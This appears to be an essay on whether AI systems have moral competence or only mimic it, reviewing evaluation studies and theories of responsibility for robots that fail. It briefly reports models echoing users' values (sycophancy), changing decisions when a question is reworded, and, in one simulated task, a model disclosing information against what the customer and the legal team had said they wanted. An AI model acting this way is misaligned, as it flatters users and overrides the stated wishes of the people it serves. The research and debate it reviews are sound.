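In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, published a proposal in *Nature* for better tests. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes it with the help of one of the group, the philosopher Joshua May. The proposal distinguishes two things:

- *Moral performance* is producing morally appropriate outputs.
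- *Moral competence* is producing them on the basis of the considerations that are morally relevant.

The main obstacle to telling moral mimicry from moral competence is what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of assessing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

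This kind of competence is close to what Arpaly and Markovits require for moral worth, but it is weaker than moral agency. A model could weigh every relevant consideration correctly by standards that belong only to its makers. It would then be morally competent but still a moral mimic, in the sense that its behaviour didn't come from its own values. A test of competence can't rule out this kind of mimicry, though it can rule out simpler kinds, in which a model repeats a familiar answer or reacts to the wording of a question.

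Haas and colleagues recommend several ways to tell mimicry from competence. One is to use unfamiliar cases, because models have been trained on the well-known dilemmas and a great deal of commentary on them. Another is to change the details of a case and check that the model's verdict changes when it should and not otherwise. For example, deceiving your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

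Another test is to press the model to reverse its answer. A competent model should keep its answer if the user only says he disagrees, but change it if he points out something important that it missed. The manager's instruction to the pool robot and the lifeguard's correction differ in the same way.

One study gives some reason to worry about how models would do. According to IBM Think, Anthropic studied more than 300,000 conversations with its model Claude and found that Claude often repeated the values users had expressed and strongly resisted them in only about 3% of conversations. This doesn't prove that Claude gives in too easily, because most people who ask for help with a speech or a career decision aren't saying anything that calls for resistance. To find out whether it does, a tester would have to apply pressure in cases where giving in was clearly a mistake.

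### A worked pair of cases

Moore and Gottlieb's lecture slides, *Moral evaluations*, use two cases to show how altered details work. A married couple want a child, but the husband is infertile and doesn't know it. In the first case, his father offers to help, insists on having sex with the wife, and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the second, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows about it and agrees.

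In both cases, the husband would be the half-brother of the child he was raising. A model that reacted mainly to this relationship might condemn both as incest, but one that responded to the deception would treat them very differently, as most people would.

However, the two cases differ in several ways at once. A model could get them both right by disapproving of the word "hide" and approving of the word "licensed". To find out what its verdict depends on, we would need to change one thing at a time:

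1. The father donates through a clinic, and everyone knows and agrees.
2. The father donates through the same clinic, but he and the wife hide this from the husband.
3. The case is the same as the first, except that the clinic is on the other side of town.
4. The husband is deceived as in the second case, but the description avoids words like "hide" and "secret". It says that the clinic's letters go to the father's house and that the husband believes the child is biologically his.

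A model that takes the deception into account should rate the second and fourth cases worse than the first and third. A model that rates every case as wrong would be perfectly consistent, but consistency alone doesn't show moral competence, since a film is also consistent. A model that reacts to the word "hide" would get the second case right and the fourth wrong.

We could then add pressure to the first case. The user might say "I still think it's wrong" several times, which gives the model no reason to change its verdict. Or the user might reveal that the husband agreed only because his father had threatened to throw the couple out of their home, which does give the model a reason to change it.

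Someone with a religious objection to donor conception might call all four cases wrong, but that wouldn't show he was incompetent. The test should therefore ask *how* wrong each one is, since he would presumably still think that deceiving the husband made things worse. Haas and colleagues recognise the more general difficulty that reasonable moral views vary between cultures, so there may be no single set of correct answers.

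If a model passed every version, including many that nobody had written before, that would be good evidence that it isn't replaying stored answers. It would also be good evidence that the model's verdicts depend on whether the husband has really agreed, but it wouldn't show whether the husband matters to the model.

### What most tests have measured

Few published tests come close to this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with some standard, such as the majority view of paid volunteers. Only 28 checked whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Seven used some form of moral Turing test.

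Snoswell and colleagues are most concerned that nearly all the papers gave models a short description in which someone had already picked out the details that mattered. If we ask a model what to do when a child is drowning and the lifeguard is asleep, we have done most of the task for it by identifying those two facts. A robot at a real pool would have to notice the child among fifty swimmers and other distractions.

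In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes by giving moral cases to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to ordinary people. Both groups had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Other people then compared pairs of answers without having to reach a verdict on the cases.

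The first experiment used 12 short stories from earlier research, and 590 people judged the answers. No model did significantly worse than the human participants on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four. The second experiment used 12 new stories with less morally loaded language and with the relevant features mixed in with irrelevant details. This time 586 people judged the answers, and three of the six models did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o no longer did better than people, but it did no worse.

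Kilov and colleagues report the results as differences in log-odds, which are easier to understand as percentages. If a model's score is β and the human score is 0, the model's answer should win a comparison with the human one with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for identifying the relevant features fell moderately, from 0.14 in the first experiment to −0.35 in the second. At those scores, judges would have preferred its answer to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and about 41% in the second.

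The comparison also has limits. All six models are now old. The researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story, so the models were compared with people at their most thoughtful. In the second experiment, the judges rated professional moral philosophers no higher than ordinary people. Philosophers may be no better at this, or the judges may have been unable to recognise a better analysis, in which case we should trust their ratings of the models less too.

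The models gave sensible answers to new stories, so they weren't simply replaying answers to those stories. But some of the skill they appeared to have in the first experiment came from whoever decided which details to keep.

### A more optimistic reading

Tests can also go beyond verdicts by marking the reasoning. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 moral dilemmas, and experts wrote criteria for a good analysis of each one. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models on average met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. We would expect roughly this pattern from models that had learned to sound inoffensive without learning to think the problem through.

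Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, disagree. (Lazar also worked on both of the more sceptical studies above.) They point out that the philosophers were listing everything that might matter, whereas the models were writing an answer, and a good answer doesn't mention everything. So Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write marking schemes as well. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models included between 84% and 89% of what the philosophers had included. Their ordinary answers had scored only 68% to 72%.

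They also found that about 44% of the human marking schemes broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by about 18 points on average, a large enough change to make the original low scores hard to interpret.

But LLaMA 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, captured 81% of the philosophers' considerations, only a few points fewer than the leading models. Its ordinary answers scored just 54%. If such a weak model can write nearly as complete a list, then writing the list probably depends mostly on knowing what people bring up in moral discussions, which we would expect a model to learn from its training text.

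Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that listing considerations is different from organising them into a good argument. Their results make it hard to claim that models can't identify the considerations that matter. But the results do little to solve the facsimile problem, because a very good facsimile would identify them too.

### Do models have stable preferences?

If a model's answers came from weighing values, we would expect them to be consistent with one another. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that the choices were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models. One of their measures was how often a model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, which it couldn't do if it were ranking the three by how good they are.

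This is evidence that models have values in the least demanding sense, meaning that they rank options and choose accordingly. Later work makes this less clear.

Wasson and colleagues tested five models in early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They showed each model pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each description illustrated a breach of one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. Comparing each principle with every other takes 21 questions. They asked these questions at six levels of severity and with the descriptions in both orders, which gave 12 sets of answers for each model and 60 in total. They read off the probability that the model gave to each option instead of collecting many answers to each question.

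They then applied three standards:

- A single ranking of the principles predicts the more probable answer to every question. This was true of 36 of the 60 sets.
- A single ranking predicts every answer with a probability of at least 90%. Only 8 sets met this standard, and 6 of them came from GPT-5.2.
- The answers could come from switching between several rankings. This was true of 13 sets. (It isn't as easy to satisfy as it sounds. If a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, every ranking it uses must put A above C, so it can't choose C over A half the time.)

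Wasson and colleagues describe the structure they found as weak and unstable, but the first result is far above chance. Twenty-one questions with two options each can be answered in 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways, and only 7! = 5,040 of these fit a single ranking of seven principles. Random answers would therefore meet the first standard about once in 416 attempts, whereas the models met it in more than half.

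However, a model could also meet it while ignoring morality. Suppose the first sentence in every pair came from whichever principle was earlier in the alphabet. A model that always chose the first sentence would then produce a perfect ranking, with authority as the worst principle to violate and sanctity as the least bad. When the researchers swapped the sentences, its ranking would reverse.

This is why the second order of presentation matters, and the models did badly on it. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, swapping the sentences changed the ranking or whether there was one. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) had already found that models' verdicts could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case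 1" and "Case 2".

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, a clear ranking emerged for four of the five models, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much like most people's ranking. But for three of those four, it didn't match the ranking in any individual set. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies, although they used different models and different choices.

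There are two reasons to be cautious about what these failures show. Wasson and colleagues had to switch off the models' ability to reason before answering, and they don't know whether reasoning would make the answers more consistent. People's moral judgements also depend on the order of the questions, and people still have values, so an effect of this kind alone doesn't show a lack of them.

### Rewording a decision

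In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested what nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, do when they appear to be acting instead of just judging. The models were given three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. An engineer wants it to enter a code that will stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, it can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer asks a financial company how it uses his data, and the model has to decide whether to tell him directly or only send a link.

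Each scenario came in five wordings with the same morally relevant facts, and at five levels of seriousness. For example, the leak might be contained, or it might threaten a school. The researchers ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They didn't assume that one choice was right, but they measured whether a model:

- made the same choice under different wordings
- moved consistently in one direction, if at all, as the stakes rose
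- avoided choosing almost at random
- chose correctly in extra versions where everyone concerned wanted the same thing and the rules allowed it

The models did fairly well on the second measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost very little and in 2% when it would take half the customer's pension. Unlike a recording, the model responded sensibly to a relevant change.

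The models did much worse on the first. For eight of the nine, rewording alone changed how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario at one level of seriousness. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest change was 99 points, so it almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another, although nothing that mattered had changed. A model's score in one scenario was also a poor guide to its score in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 for the leak and 0.21 for the customer's data.

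The third measure is more questionable. It scores a model as 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often it acts at a given level of seriousness, so a model that acts half the time gets 0. But both choices in the main scenarios are supposed to be defensible. Someone who thought two options were equally good might reasonably toss a coin, and this wouldn't show that she had no values. The effect of wording is much harder to excuse, because an indifferent person would be indifferent under every wording.

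Libert and colleagues offer two explanations, and their results fit both. A model might have a stable policy that its sensitivity to wording obscures, in which case better training could help. Or it might have no underlying policy and only respond differently to different strings of words. In that case, these models wouldn't have values even in the least demanding sense, at least in situations like these.

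Three scenarios are too few to settle the matter, and the study measures a failing better than it measures competence, so its high scores are less informative. Several smaller models scored almost perfectly on the leak scenario because they did what the engineer asked however serious the leak was, and behaved correctly in the clear-cut versions. Libert and colleagues think this deserves a high score because the behavior is stable and people can override it. But a good executor would behave the same way, so a model can get full marks for coherence by consistently carrying out other people's wishes.

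A model's refusal to give up a value also doesn't show that the value is its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always told the customer how the company used his data, whatever the wording. It often did so even in versions where the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said he would rather read the policy online. A firm habit would produce the same behavior as a firm commitment to openness, and telling him in these versions did the customer no good.

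### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Asking models to explain their verdicts might tell us more if we also checked whether the reasons they give actually produced those verdicts. Many of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed asked for explanations, but none of them made this check. A model could condemn the secret sperm donation because of the word "hide" and then write an excellent paragraph about the husband's right to know.

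There is evidence that the explanations aren't always reliable. MINT Lab describes a study by Samway and colleagues (2025) of more than 50 models, using 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by letting or making another person die. Models appealed more often to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more often to consequences when they explained an answer they had already given. If the reasons depend on when we ask for them, at least some of them probably didn't decide the answer.

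An earlier study by Nunes and colleagues (2024) compared the general values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed with their judgements about particular cases. The endorsements explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in the judgements, compared with 17% to 38% for people. People's stated values were therefore a better guide to their judgements than the models' were, though still not an especially good one. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

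A more direct approach would be to look inside the model. Libert and colleagues suggest connecting failures like those they found to a model's internal workings. Suppose researchers could identify the part of a model that represents whether the husband has agreed. They could change only that part, without changing the text of the case, and see whether the verdict changed. If it did, and if the same thing happened in cases unlike anything in the training text, we would have much better evidence that the model was responding to consent than its essays could provide.

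This might largely solve the facsimile problem, but it would not show whether the model feels anything for the husband, or whether its concern for consent is its own or only that of the people who trained it.

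## Who is responsible when a machine only mimics morality?

If the playback argument is right, parents owe the pool robot no thanks for rescuing their child and have no reason to blame it for leaving their child to drown. Parents whose child drowned will want to know whom to blame instead, but the argument implies only that the values behind the robot's actions belong to somebody else.

### Moral entities that are not moral agents

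Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that computers are not moral agents, but she doesn't treat them as mere natural phenomena like the weather. She identifies five conditions in the traditional account of moral agency and thinks that computer systems meet four of them. For example, the pool robot moves, and its movements can help or harm a child. She argues that computers fail the remaining condition because they can't have an "intending to act", a mental state that arises from an agent's freedom.

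Johnson still thinks computer systems have a kind of intentionality. Designers build the pool robot to rescue people and a manager switches it on for that purpose, so their intentions shape what it does even when they aren't there. She therefore calls such systems moral entities, but not moral agents.

If a branch falls into the pool and traps a child under the water, that is terrible, but there is nothing morally wrong with the branch. If a robot ignores children without wristbands, something is morally wrong with the robot because people made it behave that way, even if the robot isn't to blame. This contrast holds whether or not intending to act requires a freedom that machines can't have.

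### Hew's rule and a drowning

In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, Hew gives a rule for assigning responsibility. If tracing who supplied a machine's rules always leads back to people outside the machine, those people hold all the responsibility for it, and the machine itself holds none.

Hew leaves open how people should divide the responsibility. If a military robot makes an unauthorised attack, we have to choose between the programmer and the commanding officer. The answer depends on how far the attack resulted from a fault in the robot or from the officer's misuse of it.

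Suppose a girl in a blue swimming costume starts to drown and the pool's rescue robot doesn't move. Its trainer had used only dummies in red costumes. The maker never tested it with other colours, but warned in the manual that a lifeguard must always be present. The owner read the warning but dismissed the lifeguard to save money.

In this case the robot was faulty and the owner used it incorrectly. All three people did something wrong, but the owner probably deserves the most blame, because the lifeguard was there to deal with failures like this one. If the manual had promised that the robot could replace a lifeguard, much of the owner's blame would move to the maker. If the trainer had reported the problem and the maker had sold the robot regardless, the trainer would deserve little blame. The robot would deserve none in any of these cases, so none of the three people could reduce their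 own share by blaming it.

The rule covers responsibility for the robot, not for the girl's death. If a lifeguard had been on duty but looking at his phone, he would be as much to blame for her death as anyone, although he supplied none of the robot's rules.

The robot's lack of responsibility also doesn't mean that people have all of it. When lightning kills a swimmer, the lightning isn't responsible, but usually nobody else is either. Hew could reply that lightning just happens, whereas people decide to build and use machines. That difference is important, but it is less clear that deciding to build or use a machine makes people blameworthy for everything it goes on to do.

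### When nobody foresaw the failure

Suppose the staff at another pool are much more careful. The trainer uses dummies in every colour, the maker runs ten thousand simulated rescues, and the owner follows the manual. The robot keeps learning from the swimmers. Children wave at it for fun and complain when it lifts them out, and it treats their complaints as correction. By August it has learned to ignore anyone who waves, so when a boy in trouble waves at it, it does not rescue him and he drowns.

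Matthias (2004), whom Hew discusses, thinks such cases leave a "responsibility gap". It would be unjust to blame people for what they couldn't predict, but blaming the machine would conflict with how we traditionally assign responsibility. He points out that a learning machine's rules can change after it leaves the factory, and that we use unpredictable machines because simpler ones can't do the work.

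Hew accepts that machines can be unpredictable but says this doesn't transfer any responsibility to them. If you switch on a machine that builds things, without knowing what it will build, you are responsible for whatever it builds. Matthias suggests that society as a whole chooses to use risky technology. Hew replies that individuals make these choices, and that if they were coerced, whoever coerced them is responsible.

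This is a good reply when the risk was unreasonable. A company that lets a robot learn from whoever happens to be in the pool should expect it to learn something bad eventually, even if nobody can predict what, so the company deserves blame for taking that chance.

But suppose there were no lifeguards to hire, and robots like this one had saved hundreds of children at other pools. Then it is hard to say what anyone did wrong. Similarly, a doctor who gives a child a vaccine, knowing that it very rarely causes a fatal reaction, isn't to blame when it does.

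Taken literally, Hew's rule also makes the swimmers partly responsible for the boy's death. All they did was object to being lifted out of the water, but in doing so they supplied some of the robot's rules, which puts them at the end of one of the chains. Hew could say that their share of the responsibility is tiny, but it seems more likely that they have none.

Deserving blame is different from having to answer for what happened. Even if the maker did nothing wrong, it may owe the family an explanation and compensation, and may have to withdraw the robot. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, mention the similar case of dog owners, whom we can hold responsible for what their dogs do even though they don't fully control them. They also cite a proposal that everyone who uses a self-driving car should pay a tax or buy compulsory insurance to cover the risks they impose on others.

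Regulation of this kind could ensure that the boy's family receives compensation, but it can't make anyone deserve blame. Formosa and Ryan acknowledge that some people will still want someone punished, which the philosopher John Danaher calls a "retribution gap". But if everyone was careful, punishing one of them would add another injustice to the boy's death.

Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing could accept "blank cheque" responsibility for a robot in advance, in return for social prestige. A director of the pool company might do this. The parents would know whom to approach, and the director would have a strong reason to insist on good testing. But if he had insisted on it and a child died anyway, his promise would make him a voluntary scapegoat without making him guilty of anything.

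### Delegated agency

In *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, Radanliev (2026) defines moral agency as the capacity for intentional action that rests on accountability and an understanding of norms. Artificial agency is behaviour that looks goal-directed but comes from objectives that people programmed or trained into a system. It becomes *delegated* agency when people authorise and limit it for a particular purpose. People can also delegate moral authority, the legitimate capacity to make decisions that carry moral weight, but Radanliev thinks responsibility stays with the people who design the system and delegate to it.

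Radanliev illustrates this with old stories about artificial protectors. Talos, an automated guardian in Greek myth, had a limited job and a single point of failure. The Golem of Jewish folklore was a protector that people could override. For each, he asks what authority people gave it, how they could interrupt it, and where things went wrong.

We can ask these questions about the robot that ignored the girl in blue. The owner gave it complete authority to decide who needed rescuing. Once the lifeguard had gone, nobody was there to overrule it. The failure began in training, and the maker didn't catch it in testing. A company can ask these questions before anyone drowns, which makes them more useful in that respect than Hew's chains.

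They are less helpful with the boy who waved. Radanliev argues that the ethical failures of artificial intelligence are best understood as failures of governance. This fits an owner who dismisses the lifeguard, but the careful company may not have governed its robot badly. He accepts that opacity and limited control make it harder to say who is responsible, but still places the responsibility "unambiguously" with people and institutions. That is easier to accept as a claim about who should have to answer than about who deserves blame.

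His account also gives no independent support to the playback argument. He adopts a restrictive definition of moral agency and assumes that artificial systems don't meet it, so someone who thinks a machine could understand norms will reject the account from the start.

### Standards for machines that are only approximately moral

People responsible for a machine need to know how it ought to behave. In a 2009 article in Philosophy Now, Steve Torrance suggests that we could work this out without first deciding whether the machine is a moral agent.

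Torrance distinguishes moral producers from moral consumers, which are roughly moral agents and moral patients. A robot soldier might be a producer without being a consumer, because it would decide whom to kill but feel nothing.

He doesn't insist that the soldier really has responsibilities. Even if robots are only tools, he says, we will need a "paraethics", quasi-moral expectations about how they treat us and how we treat them. Robots in medicine, policing and war would each need their own precepts, and he expects us to require manufacturers to build these in before large-scale production. We would also have to learn to treat robots responsibly without regarding them as human.

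A paraethics for pool robots might require them to rescue people whether or not they have paid, not to injure one swimmer to reach another, and to call staff when they are unsure. This is compatible with the weak reading of the playback argument, since a robot could meet every standard and still deserve no credit. The standards would really be instructions to the manufacturer. If people often say that a robot "failed in its duty", they may start to think that no one else failed in theirs.

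### Responsibility by appearance

In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) points out that we never have direct access to other people's minds, even in court, and that we hold people responsible because of how they appear to us. He thinks we should likewise assign robots *virtual* responsibility to the extent that they appear to be moral agents.

Coeckelbergh doesn't think we can always trace responsibility back to the designer. Somebody installs a speed bump to slow traffic, but artefacts can always have effects that nobody expected. If a robot appeared to choose freely and to understand right and wrong, he says, we could hold it virtually responsible whatever was going on inside it. We could also virtually blame or punish it, which would only require it to *appear* unhappy. He doubts such punishment would do much good and suspects it might make society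 less humane.

He also says that robots don't yet appear to be moral agents. Until they do, we should blame the users and designers when something goes wrong, unless they can show that they weren't responsible. This default is sensible in the case of the drowned boy, whose parents are unlikely to have access to the robot's records.

Judging by appearances becomes a problem when robots start to look like moral agents. When we judge a lifeguard by his face and behaviour, we can usually assume that nobody designed his face to influence us. Coeckelbergh notes that designers can give a robot whatever appearance they want. A company worried about lawsuits could build a robot that hangs its head and sobs after every failure, and if we went by appearances, we would put some of the blame on the robot. Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people already tend to treat robots as morally responsible when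 the robots clearly aren't.

### Admitting robots to the moral community

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that some robots could be responsible in the ordinary sense. The argument starts from P. F. Strawson's idea that to be a responsible agent is to be a fitting target of practices such as praise, blame and resentment. Gogoshin finds that in these practices we respond mainly to behaviour. We seldom ask people why they did the right thing, and when we ask about motives, the answers are unreliable.

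Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment is unpleasant, so it gives him a reason to keep his promises in future. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if his friend had never resented it. In Gogoshin's view, praise and blame therefore train people to follow moral rules without directly making them more sensitive to moral reasons, which is a bit like programming them. A robot that reliably followed the rules for its role would meet the same standard, so it would be morally responsible and could join the moral community. Requiring more would probably exclude many people.

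This challenges the playback argument's third premise, that nothing without values of its own is a moral agent. But we may judge people by their behaviour because it is usually our best evidence of their reasons. That is why we give less credit to the lifeguard who dived in because of the rich father. Gogoshin agrees that we value acting for moral reasons, and argues only that our practices are bad at detecting it. This explains why we sometimes praise the wrong people, but it isn't a reason to stop caring whether we do.

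Admitting the pool robot to the moral community also wouldn't settle whom the parents should blame. Gogoshin accepts that a robot can't feel guilty or be forgiven, but argues that an agent can be responsible even if actively blaming it is never appropriate. So even if the robot were a responsible member of the community, the parents would still have to direct any blame at people. Gogoshin doesn't claim that membership would give robots the rights of sentient members.

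### Safe machines or moral machines?

We could avoid some of this confusion by not calling machines moral. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, think engineers should build safe machines and describe them as safe. Lift doors have sensors so that they don't close on people, and lawnmowers have guards over their blades, but nobody thinks these machines need to reason about ethics. Working in a morally important setting doesn't change this. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but it doesn't have to be moral.

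They worry that calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe it cares about them, which could help a company sell the robot. They propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Formosa and Ryan reply that safety isn't always enough. A robot that won't push you into a river counts as safe even if it wouldn't try to pull you out. A robotic nurse may have to decide which of two patients to treat first, and making it safer doesn't settle whose safety matters more. Safety can also conflict with other values, as when a patient refuses her medicine. They think some machines, though not ones as simple as a toaster, should weigh such considerations themselves when asking a person would be impossible or too slow.

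The river example is less convincing than the other two. A pool robot with only a lifting reflex would rescue people without weighing one option against another. But if two children are drowning at once, something other than "be safe" has to determine which one the robot reaches first.

Even so, the decision remains with people. Sison and Redín answer the claim that machines like these are inevitable by pointing out that people decide whether to release them. If a self-driving car has to choose whom to hit because there is no time to ask anyone, that is partly because somebody put it on the road. Likewise, the pool's owner is responsible for leaving a robot to choose between two children, even if it chooses in half a second.

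The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Formosa and Ryan mainly defend Moor's explicit ethical agents, which needn't be conscious or deserve praise. Someone who accepts the playback argument can agree with Formosa and Ryan that a pool robot should be able to weigh one child's danger against another's, and with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that the company shouldn't advertise the robot as moral.

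### Where mimicry is good enough

If one pool has a robot that saves 99 of every 100 drowning children, and another has a kind lifeguard who saves 90, parents should take their children to the first. Their children's survival matters much more than whether the rescuer has values of its own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a system called Corti, which listens to emergency calls and warns the operator if the caller may be at risk of a heart attack. Corti doesn't need to care about the caller, because its job is to give an accurate warning to the operator, who makes the decision.

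In cases like these, mimicry is good enough if it is reliable, meaning that the robot still acts well in situations unlike those in which its makers tested it. Some language models fall well short of this, changing their decisions when someone rewords the question.

Mimicry is not enough when people want the attitude behind the conduct. Suppose a care robot visits a lonely old man every morning, brings his pills and asks about his late wife. It may do these tasks very well, but if he wants somebody to be glad that he is still alive, the robot can only act as if it were glad. Formosa and Ryan think that pretended emotions needn't deceive if everyone knows they are pretended, as with an actor. This may be right, but the old man could know that the robot is pretending and still be lonely. They also mention the worry that people could use such robots to justify neglecting the elderly.

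Another concern is that we will get worse at moral decisions if machines make them for us. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that Aristotle thought practising such decisions was part of living well. Formosa and Ryan reply that it would be perverse to reject better decision-makers just so we could keep making worse decisions ourselves. They are clearly right about the pool, because saving a child matters more than developing a lifeguard's character. Their reply is weaker when the decision belongs to a particular person, as when Adam has to decide what should happen to his father.

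Mimicry is also inadequate when somebody has to apologise. The pool company could program its robot to say that it was sorry about the boy who waved. Gogoshin accepts that people who blame someone would probably not be satisfied by what they took to be a performance of guilt or sorrow. The parents would have good reason to find the robot's apology insulting, and to expect the people who decided to put it beside the pool to come and apologise themselves.
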